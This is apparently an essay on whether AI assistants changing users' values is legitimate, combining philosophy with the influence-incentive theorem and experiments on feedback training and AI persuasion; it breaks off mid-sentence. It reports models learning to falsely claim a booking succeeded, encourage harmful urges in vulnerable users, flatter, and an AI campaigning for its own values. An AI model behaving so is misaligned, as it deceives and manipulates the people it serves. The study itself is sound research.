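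Later approval is easy to dismiss when it is plainly unreasonable, as in Harman's example of a drug that makes people happy with terrible choices. But she thinks that Mary's love for her child would be perfectly reasonable and still couldn't justify having the child, because Mary doesn't love that child yet. In general, a preference can be reasonable after a choice and unreasonable before it, even if the person has learned nothing new in between. Beliefs may differ in this respect, since they always aim at the truth. A later self who knows at least as much as the present one may therefore be an authority on what is true but not on what to want.

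In one of Harman's examples, she is considering joining the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority, but she knows that the army would make her more respectful of it and that she would come to value the change. Harman argues that expecting to value the change is no reason to join. One thing she says can undermine such reasoning is being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. After option (c), Ruth may see the woman who fought over a hedge as a stranger. Her approval could then be sincere, well informed and reasonable, and still not show whether the assistant was right to change her.

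The political theorist Jon Elster studied a related kind of contentment, using the fable of the fox that decides some grapes are sour because it can't reach them. He called this an adaptive preference, one that people form because an option is out of reach, without intending to and usually without noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately reshaping one's own desires, as a Stoic does. A rough test is to give the fox a ladder. If it now wants the grapes, it was indifferent only because it couldn't reach them.

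This test could expose a shallow version of option (c). If Ruth has stopped caring about the strip only because she is tired of losing arguments, an offer of a free survey might revive her interest. If her values have really changed, she will refuse it. Her case also differs from that of the fox, which adjusts to a world it can't change, because the assistant changes Ruth while she could still get what she wanted.

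The label also gives outsiders an excuse to dismiss anyone who is content with a life they pity. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised applying it to deaf people who prefer to be deaf. Harman agrees that their preference isn't misguided, though she thinks being deaf is worse than hearing, which many deaf people would dispute. Similarly, when calm neighbours are content, that isn't a sign that something is wrong with them just because somebody else would rather they kept fighting.

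### "They object now"

If later approval is so unreliable, one alternative is to give the person's present objections the final say. Decision theory seems to support this, because anyone who judges only by present values will see nearly every change in their final wants as a loss. Owen currently values the strip at 10, so he has reason to prevent a change that would make him value it at 1, because he would then give it away.

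But this would forbid far too many changes. Many children object to school, and a bigot may be horrified to hear that he will one day love a foreign son-in-law. People who defended slavery would have objected to learning to despise it. If present objections were always decisive, only people who already partly agreed with a moral improvement could legitimately undergo it.

Perhaps half agreeing is more common than it sounds. The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the term "aspiration" for working towards a value that one can't yet fully appreciate. Daniel goes to more concerts because he has an inkling that jazz is worth the effort. He can't give a jazz lover's reasons, but he isn't acting blindly. Owen may likewise hate his temper long before he knows what a calm life is like. Callard's account doesn't cover people who have no inkling at all, so it fits the reformed hothead better than the bigot.

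Another philosopher, L. A. Paul, doubts that people can see even that far ahead in some cases. She calls an experience transformative if someone can't know what it is like until they have it and it also changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is the standard example. A woman can't properly imagine having a child before she has one, and afterwards she judges her choice by values that the child helped to form. Paul's argument weakens both slogans, because the earlier self doesn't know what she is choosing and the later self's values are partly a result of the choice.

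Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, denies that parenthood is beyond imagining and adds that, even if it were, a woman could choose rationally by relying on what parents tell her. She considers the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their children exist and may take this to show that having them was the better choice. The objection is more serious for option (d). Someone considering the treatment could ask a thousand people who have had it, and all of them might recommend it because it removed whatever would have made them complain. The most useful witnesses would be people who stopped the treatment and could compare, which is another reason to prefer reversible changes.

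In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Richard Pettigrew considers people who know that a choice is likely to change their values, such as the choice to become a parent. He proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of what they value. Leaving out the past for simplicity, suppose that Ruth today rates option (c) at 2 and being left alone at 8. After (c), she would rate her life at 9, and if left alone, she would rate it at 6. With equal weights, (c) scores (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5 and being left alone scores (8 + 6) / 2 = 7. If the future self gets three-quarters of the weight, (c) scores higher, at 7.25 to 6.5.

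So the answer depends on the weights, and philosophers disagree about how to set them. Anyone who can control the future self's ratings can also manipulate the average. If the assistant can make the changed Ruth so blissful that she rates her life at 15, (c) wins by 8.5 to 7 even with equal weights. One response is to give less weight to selves who have little in common with the present one. Another is to point out that Pettigrew's method is for people choosing for themselves. Ruth may be entitled to gamble on her future self's happiness, but it doesn't follow that the assistant may do it for her.

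### Values drift anyway

A sceptic can object that ordinary life never meets this standard. When people join a new workplace, church or circle of friends, they usually pick up some of its values. At first they may only pretend to share them, but pretending is tiring, and in time many come to hold them sincerely. Few could say when this happened or whether they could have stopped it. Much of growing up and fitting in looks doubtful by Ammann's criterion, yet most people don't feel that anyone has wronged them.

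In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) extends the point to whole generations. He assumes that human cultures are very plastic, that over the last 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He infers that people's descendants will soon have very different values with or without AI, and may be powerful enough to get their way while their elders are still alive. Hanson concludes that the future was never going to be "aligned", and that much fear of AI is really fear of change. He adds that most people would probably have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance.

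In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he goes further and calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". Evolution gave people a fear of strange and powerful rivals, but he thinks it is a mistake to direct that fear at one's own offspring, because natural selection doesn't favour one generation over those that follow. This reason is weak for anyone who doesn't already use natural selection as a guide to what to want. The argument also concerns successors more than living people. Ruth's granddaughter could grow up not caring about boundaries without anyone having changed Ruth's own values.

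In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's criticism as a denial of two beliefs held by people who worry about AI, namely that AIs are more likely than future humans to kill everyone or seize power, and that they are more likely to have values that would make the future nearly worthless. Hanson thinks neither is true, so he sees no reason to fear AIs more than future humans. But someone could accept Hanson's factual claims and draw the opposite conclusion, as Carlsmith has done elsewhere. If values would drift somewhere terrible even without AI, people who care about the future have a reason to try harder to steer it rather than worry less.

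Hanson's later work also makes ordinary cultural drift look less harmless. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and when one drifted into bad habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single elite world culture, which changes fast and has few rivals to correct it. He thinks lower fertility and less war are plausible effects. If he is right, humanity may already be losing some of its appetite for conflict without AI. However, Hanson judges cultural change by whether the culture survives, which is a different test from whether the change was legitimate, because a people could choose its values freely and still die out.

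Hanson's account of drift also suggests how AI could make it worse. A village priest might influence a few hundred people, and the next village had a different priest. A popular assistant talks to hundreds of millions, so the same nudge can reach people who would once have disagreed with each other. AI could also make values change faster, which would leave less time for the young and the old to argue and for everyone to see how the new values work in practice. Hanson doubts that older people would be safe if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

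Concentrated control raises a different problem. Nobody chose most of the value changes of the past, but if one company can decide which way its users' values move, some people get to choose other people's values. Deliberate influence of this kind is not new, since rulers have always encouraged patriotism and employers have always praised hard work, but these precedents mainly show that some familiar changes were also illegitimate. Those rulers also faced competing influence from priests, rebels and foreign books that they didn't control.

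Past societies also had ways to reverse a change in values. A generation that stopped valuing liberty could learn to value it again from dissidents, old books or neighbouring countries. That would be harder if the AI assistants that changed people's values also taught their children and summarised the old books. These replies depend on how many people use AI systems, how similar the systems are and how much they change people. They don't show that one assistant influencing two neighbours does anything worse than a persuasive vicar would.

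### The regress

Every test based on approval relies on Ruth's meta-preferences, which an assistant could also shape. The problem would exist even without the assistant. If her approval of being influenced needs its own justification, she can appeal only to a further preference, which would need justifying too. Something outside her has shaped her preferences at every level.

The same problem can arise in practice without anyone attacking Ruth's higher standards directly. In a puzzle popular in online discussions, Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. If he accepts, he will find the next pill a little easier to accept. The assistant could change Ruth in a similar way, with her permission. Suppose it asks her each month whether it may make her 5% less attached to standing up for herself, and each month a slightly more agreeable Ruth says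 yes. After five years, 0.95<sup>60</sup> of the attachment remains, which is less than 5%. She approved of every step, both beforehand and afterwards, but would have been appalled if someone had shown her the end result at the start.

Ruth could protect herself by setting a limit in advance and asking her sister to enforce it. But if she later sincerely wants to go further, she will have to obey an earlier self she no longer agrees with. Another test is to compare her with the person she would have become without the assistant. This avoids relying on her approval, but it would also rule out improvements that only the assistant could have brought about.

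The regress does not seem enough to show that legitimate and illegitimate change are really the same, although some people draw that conclusion. People's standards for judging evidence also come from their upbringing, and nobody has ever checked all of them from the outside, yet learning from a survey is still different from being brainwashed. A person can examine one of her standards while relying on the others, as long as some of those have a different origin from the one she is examining.

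Ammann's criterion has an advantage because it concerns abilities as well as attitudes. An outsider can check whether Ruth knows what the assistant is doing, whether she can switch it off and whether she still hears from people who disagree with it. None of this depends on her approval. The criterion doesn't end the regress completely, since Ruth might be able to reverse the change but have no wish to. Her old letters, or a sister who never used the assistant, could still give her a reason to reconsider. Such a reason will be much harder to find if everyone she knows has used the same assistant for ten years.

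## Why a system trained to satisfy people may change them instead

Suppose developers score an assistant by how satisfied Ruth is over the coming year. The assistant can raise its score by getting her more of what she wants, or by making her want things that are easier to get. If changing her wants is easier than satisfying them, or works where satisfying them fails, training will favour changing them. Such an objective has an influence incentive, meaning that the best-scoring behaviour includes changing the person.

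The incentive to change what people want should be especially strong where their wants conflict. Say Ruth and Owen each rate their week out of 10. While they quarrel over the strip of land, each rating is 4, for a total of 8. If the strip goes to one of them after a survey, the ratings become 9 and 2, for a total of 11. Splitting it might bring 6 and 6, for a total of 12. But if neither of them minded about boundaries any more, both might give 8, for a total of 16. Because they can't both have the whole strip, an assistant that only serves their existing wants can raise the total only so far. The incentive is weaker for a film recommender, because one viewer's film doesn't deprive another of theirs.

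The idea predates today's chatbots. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2019 that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences would try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. In 2020 David Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems short-sighted so that they wouldn't learn to benefit from such changes, but showed that details of the training could reveal the benefit anyway. In 2022 Micah Carroll, Russell and others used simulated users to estimate how a recommender system shifts people's preferences. Carroll and Russell later worked on the 2024 paper that gives the problem its fullest mathematical treatment.

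### A model in which wants can change

Researchers who train systems by trial and error usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probabilities of what each action leads to, and a reward function that scores every step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, H, called the horizon.

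Carroll and colleagues drop that last assumption. In their version, the person has a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, and the AI's actions can move the person from one θ to another. The same action can then earn different scores depending on which version of the person judges it, so a developer has to decide whose judgement counts. One natural choice is to add up the ratings that the person gives along the way:

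U = R<sub>θ<sub>0</sub></sub>(step 0) + R<sub>θ<sub>1</sub></sub>(step 1) + … + R<sub>θ<sub>H−1</sub></sub>(step H−1)

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already optimize something close to it, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

The paper's main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At every step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which turns him back. His ratings are as follows:

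| | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The first exposure scores −100 because Bob still judges it by his natural preferences. Each later exposure scores 100. Over H steps, constant exposure therefore scores −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), while doing nothing scores 10H. Over two steps, constant exposure scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted, even though he would have been horrified by this at the start.

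A stronger objection from Bob would only delay the point at which influencing him scores higher. If the first exposure scored −1,000, influence would still produce the higher total from the thirteenth step onward, with 200 at that step compared with 130 without influence. Bob could make his objection grow with the horizon, but the converted Bob could then inflate his ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

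A bolder defence is that if the converted Bob really is that much happier, perhaps the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the two Bobs rate things on a common scale, and they give an example where that assumption has a strange result. Suppose that Ruth in her present state gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while an influenced Ruth gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Over two steps, influencing her and then leaving her alone brings 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone throughout brings 5 + 5 = 10. The system scores higher by influencing Ruth because this makes her a more generous rater, even though both versions of her would rather be left alone.

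The same ratings can also arise when a system helps someone. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudge beforehand but is glad of it once she has some energy. Her ratings match Bob's exactly, but many people would approve of the trainer and hardly anyone would approve of what happens to Bob. A formula that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases the same. The model can also fail to distinguish between ways of changing someone. Because θ includes beliefs, Owen's learning what a court case costs could count as a change of θ just as much as his ceasing to care about the strip. The mathematics can show that a system gains by changing someone, but whether the change is legitimate depends on facts that the ratings leave out.

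### The theorem

Theorem 1 of the paper extends the result beyond Bob. It covers cases with two reward functions, an original and a changed one, where every action has a certain outcome, only a particular "influence action" brings about the change, and nothing reverses it. (Bob's case is slightly different, since he can change back.) Write r̄ for the average reward per step in the long run. Suppose some policy π satisfies

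r̄(π, after the change) − max r̄(π′, without the change) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over every policy π′ that never makes the change. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the change.

The proof works because a steady gain eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The system may lose points before the change, but only once, and afterwards it gains more than ε per step on average. If annoying Ruth while making her easier to please loses the system 50 points, but the change then adds half a point a day, the system makes up the loss after 100 days.

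The theorem applies only if the system can bring the change about and the changed person is easier to satisfy in the long run. Many changes fail the second condition. For example, a person who acquires expensive tastes becomes harder to please. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which real training may never find.

### Why planning less far ahead doesn't remove the problem

Long planning horizons make it worthwhile for a system to influence people, so an obvious remedy is to shorten them. This helps because a system that plans over three steps can't learn a manipulation that takes ten, and because some changes it could make to people will no longer gain it more reward than they lose. With a horizon of two steps, for example, the system would not change what Bob wants.

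Suppose an honest headline scores 5 and a clickbait headline scores 8, but a user who falls for the clickbait loses trust and gives everything 2 from then on. A system that looks one step ahead picks the clickbait. Over three steps, that choice totals 8 + 2 + 2 = 12, while honest headlines total 15, so a system that looks further ahead would avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a horizon long enough to account for the trust lost to clickbait may also be long enough for a system to learn that habit-forming content raises scores. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no horizon length that is safe in general.

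It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively plans. A video site might choose one video at a time, always picking the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and keep retraining its predictions on sessions that its own choices have shaped. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session, even though the system looks short-sighted. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a widely deployed system at Pinterest that is explicitly designed for longer-term goals. It rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions and to uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. Helping people find new interests may benefit them, but in this system a change in what users want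 can directly raise the score.

### Eight possible targets

Perhaps real-time reward is the wrong target. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other targets, including two of their own. Besides Bob, they use the example of Derek, adapted from Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI could encourage him, but once he became a poet he would hate it.

| Target | Whose ratings count | How it fails |
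|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | Converts Bob when the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole period | Converts Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything that follows | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
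| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives no credit for better values that only the AI could have helped them reach, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they would have changed anyway | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do, and rules out welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Serves clickbait |
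| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose that version, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Usually permits only inaction |

The final reward objective trains a system to do what people will be glad of afterwards. It gives no weight to Bob's natural preferences, so converting him earns a reward of 100 on the first step, compared with 10 for leaving him alone.

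Initial reward scores a system by what the person wanted on the first day, so the system can't improve its score by making them easier to please later. But it also treats those first preferences as permanent. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, the highest-scoring policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy content. If he recovered by chance, the system would convert him back. Asking him again every month might not help, because if he never gets the chance to recover, he will keep giving the same answer. An assistant scored by Ruth's current wishes would likewise have reason to keep telling her every morning what Owen has done to the hedge. Derek's case is odder, because the system moves him away from his original preferences in order to satisfy them. It keeps him writing since he would have approved of that before he changed.

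The last target in the table avoids choosing between versions of a person. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", and a policy π qualifies only if

EU<sub>θ</sub>(π) ≥ EU<sub>θ</sub>(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU<sub>θ</sub> is the expected total as judged by θ. "Pareto" adds that no other qualifying policy may be at least as good for every version and better for one. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career, though the rule doesn't say which. For Bob and Diana, the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

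Versions of a person whom nobody would trust also get a veto. If the assistant could have turned Ruth into someone who cares about the feud above all else, that imaginary Ruth may block an attempt at reconciliation that the real Ruth would welcome. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a service that has to show people something.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept a very risk-averse system or make moral judgements about which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wants are changing without a general theory of how to do it. That seems right, but a good friend knows a great deal about a person that ratings don't capture.

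### Whether trained systems behave this way

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what behavior training on user feedback produces in practice. They took language models already trained to behave safely, mainly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and repeatedly retrained them on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

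Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed and simulated users disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good ratings to a therapy chatbot that encouraged them, and it learned to do so. When only 2% of the chatbot's users would reward encouragement, it learned to recognise them from details of their background and still gave everyone else sensible advice. When a model trained this way was allowed to reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's good, though such reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

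Most of these results show a system gaming its ratings without changing what people want. A false report about a booking changes a belief, and the therapy chatbot mostly indulged urges users already had. The experiment closest to Bob's case involved simulated users who were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, and more users tried the harmful activity. Williams and colleagues built the higher ratings into the simulation and call the set-up unrealistic. The experiment shows that training can find an incentive to influence users when one exists, but not that real users create one. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but training was so unstable that this result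 is weak evidence either way.

A similar problem reached the public in spring 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. Users had liked the model in small trials before the release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This longer horizon should discourage flattery that people come to resent, but it could also reward slow changes in people that they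 come to like.

Meta ran a more controlled test on its own users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which of Meta AI's replies would receive a heart emoji, then used the prediction as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the assistant on at least a million prompts each. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, up from about 1 reply in 1,000 to 1.28. Its helpfulness score fell by 16% and its safety score also dropped. It became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. Sometimes it said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished.

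This result partly supports the sceptics. With real users and a real reward, training produced a simple trick that depended on when people give hearts, and there is no sign that it had to change what they want. Such tricks are probably easier to find than ways of changing people, so they should appear first, but they may not remain the best option. Han and colleagues noticed the goodbyes and limited the weight on hearts, and they now want to train for retention, engagement and trust. Making users need the assistant would do much more for retention than saying goodbye. The team also found that long-term signals like retention are much harder to predict, which may slow any move from such tricks to changing users.

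Competition between companies could strengthen the incentive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful. Here too, the measured harm is mostly to people's beliefs.

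Some evidence points the other way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested whether a preference model, which scores replies during training, favoured replies that take decisions out of users' hands. The test generated many replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and kept the one that scored highest. Choosing from more replies strengthens the effect of any preference in the scores, but this didn't reveal a strong preference for such replies. So training on human judgements doesn't inevitably create the incentive. The study adds that if the scores mostly reflect satisfaction in the moment, they may do little to discourage replies that weaken people's control over a longer period.

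### Short exchanges and paid raters

A critic can object that most of this doesn't describe how companies train chatbots. In the standard method, paid raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Ruth isn't one of the raters, and the chatbot isn't rewarded for how she feels next month. Any direct incentive is to influence the rater, and the chatbot usually has no information about that person. Williams and colleagues agree that this makes raters harder to exploit than users, since training rewards only tricks that work on the average rater.

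The objection is sound for systems trained only in that way, but companies have been moving away from such training. OpenAI and Meta have used ratings from users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes chat models in public use that are rewarded partly by models that predict user behaviour, as a stand-in for engagement. Methods for training on whole conversations are also developing. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), an assistant learns to maximise the average rating across all turns of a conversation with a simulated user. If conversations have a fixed length, this average is the real-time reward divided by a constant.

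Short exchanges and outside raters do not guarantee good behaviour either. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's well-being, argues that judging one session at a time rewards whatever feels supportive in the moment, often agreement, even if it leaves people worse off later. This resembles the clickbait problem. Williams and colleagues also cite a study with real people in which Wen and others found that training on raters' judgements can teach a model to mislead the raters about whether its answers are correct.

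Still, the critic has a point about time. A conversation may last an hour, while option (c) takes many months. A system trained on simulated users can learn to exploit only the changes those users undergo, so if a simulated Ruth's values never change, the system can't learn to raise its score by changing them. None of these experiments shows an assistant learning to change what real people want over months because doing so raises its score. They do show that systems can learn to please people in ways other than serving them, and companies are adopting the longer horizons and direct user feedback that could reward changing people. Experiments on users can address the separate question of how far conversations with AI shift people's attitudes.

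### An AI that openly promotes its own values

A system might also change people because it has values of its own and wants others to share them. It could argue for those values in public, as people with unusual opinions do. Much writing on AI risk instead describes a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to seize power. Open argument might lead to a partial value takeover, in which the AI gains some influence over what humanity wants without controlling the world.

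Suppose an AI wants a world without quarrels. If it stays quiet and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seizing complete control, it can expect to control 0.1% of the future on average. If campaigning openly would reliably shift 1% of what people do with the future, campaigning is worth ten times as much to it. This assumes that the AI values 1% of the future one-hundredth as much as the whole. An AI that would be content with a slightly calmer world has even less reason to gamble on seizing control, but one that considers any remaining quarrel a failure may prefer to gamble.

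The campaign could begin long before any AI was able to seize power. The assistant might write essays and films about people who let things go. It might also mention in passing, in millions of conversations, that the people everyone admires don't fight over hedges. The essays could be ordinary persuasion, but the passing remarks are closer to manipulation, because they present a disputed value as one that everybody already accepts.

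If an AI openly tries to change what people want, they can see what it is doing, respond and build systems that argue the other side, all of which is harder if it acts in secret. Some of the changes might also be good for everyone, such as persuading people not to go to war. However, people who are used to looking for secret schemes might overlook an AI that states its aims, and its influence could grow through many small changes that each seem harmless.

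All this assumes that AI systems have values that motivate them, and the evidence for that is mixed. Language models do show consistent preferences when researchers ask them to choose between outcomes, including some their developers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether these preferences also motivate the models. They offered models outcomes the models had ranked highly in return for better work. The work was no better than when they offered disliked outcomes or nothing. This counts against the idea that models try to spread their values, at least for the models tested. But a model can spread a view without trying to. If its answers consistently treat letting go as wiser than standing firm, Ruth will hear that view every time she asks about the hedge.

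## What experiments show about AI changing people's values

People don't always adopt the views they hear often. To find out when they do, researchers compare people who have used an AI system with similar people who haven't. Most of these experiments measure beliefs or support for policies, which are easy to ask about. Few measure values, and those that do have small samples or short follow-ups.

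### Beliefs and political opinions

In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4 believed in them less afterwards, and the effect was still there two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that such conversations have reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. A shift of that size would take someone from the middle of a group to being more sceptical than about two-thirds of it.

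These people changed their minds about facts, as Owen would if a survey showed him the true boundary. Political opinions are closer to values because supporting a policy is a preference, though usually an instrumental one.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 raised their agreement by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. In the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

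Models told to provide facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This somewhat eases the worry that an assistant will find each user's weak spots, but these models knew only people's opinions, their reasons and details such as age and party. An assistant could learn much more from years of private conversation.

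Hackenburg and colleagues also tested selecting a chatbot's replies for their effect on people. They trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one with the largest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. So a score that rewards changing people can produce more change in real people as well as simulated ones. However, this score rewarded the change directly, whereas an assistant trained for satisfaction would have to learn that changing people raises satisfaction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

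In a later series of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. They recruited elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Its advantage seems to come from the number of checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

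The total number of claims predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. The effect is therefore hard to call persuasion in the full sense. People were free to weigh and reject each claim, but few could check all 37 in a typical 14-minute conversation.

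Talking to an AI also changed what people did. When people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than a control group, while those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. But about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. They also asked 2,782 people about their political opinions again five to ten months after a single conversation, and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but had not disappeared.

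### Influence without an open argument

In option (c), the assistant never openly argues that Ruth should stop minding about boundaries. Several experiments have tested influence of this quieter kind.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues studied writing assistants whose suggestions favoured one side of a social issue. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises research of this kind, which found that people who wrote with a biased assistant later leaned towards its side. Most of them didn't notice, and warnings didn't help. An interactive assistant also had more effect than the same suggestions shown as fixed text. One possible reason is that people partly work out what they think from what they have written. If an assistant softened every letter Ruth sent to Owen, her opinion of him might soften too.

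Velez and colleagues came closer to option (c) by building an assistant much like ChatGPT, which 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever they could do so naturally in conversation. Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued with them, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden influence would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open argument by 21.

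The assistant rarely found an opening, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never heard it mention the subject. This only partly explains the small effect, because Velez and colleagues estimate that even those who heard its arguments moved by only 0.068. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard more arguments but were no more convinced. People were also slightly more likely than a control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

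This is good evidence that a company can't change its users' opinions much by slipping a line into an assistant's instructions. It is less certain to be reassuring about Ruth, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, while she may ask about the hedge every morning. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Their views moved by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The company behind Ruth's assistant could also train it to persuade, which the researchers didn't do. But Ruth may be harder to persuade than the people in the study, because the researchers chose basic income as a topic on which few people have firm opinions, and she has cared about standing up for herself for most of her life.

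A social media feed can influence people without making any arguments, by choosing whose posts they see. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to either a chronological feed or one arranged by X's algorithm (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Over seven weeks, switching to the algorithm moved people's opinions in a conservative direction. For example, they became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. One of the researchers put the effects on political opinions at about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations (PsyPost, 2026).

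Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues explain that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This matters for Ammann's test because people may be able to turn an influence off without being able to undo it. Ruth could stop using her assistant and still have the friends, reading and habits it had led her to.

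The experiment had no detectable effect on which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. They may also be much harder to shift, and a seven-week experiment is too short to show which explanation is right.

### Moral judgements

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about values. The researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative. After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, it discussed the act, with secret instructions to change the person's rating. In the other four,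 it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

If someone's rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. The average ratings were as follows:

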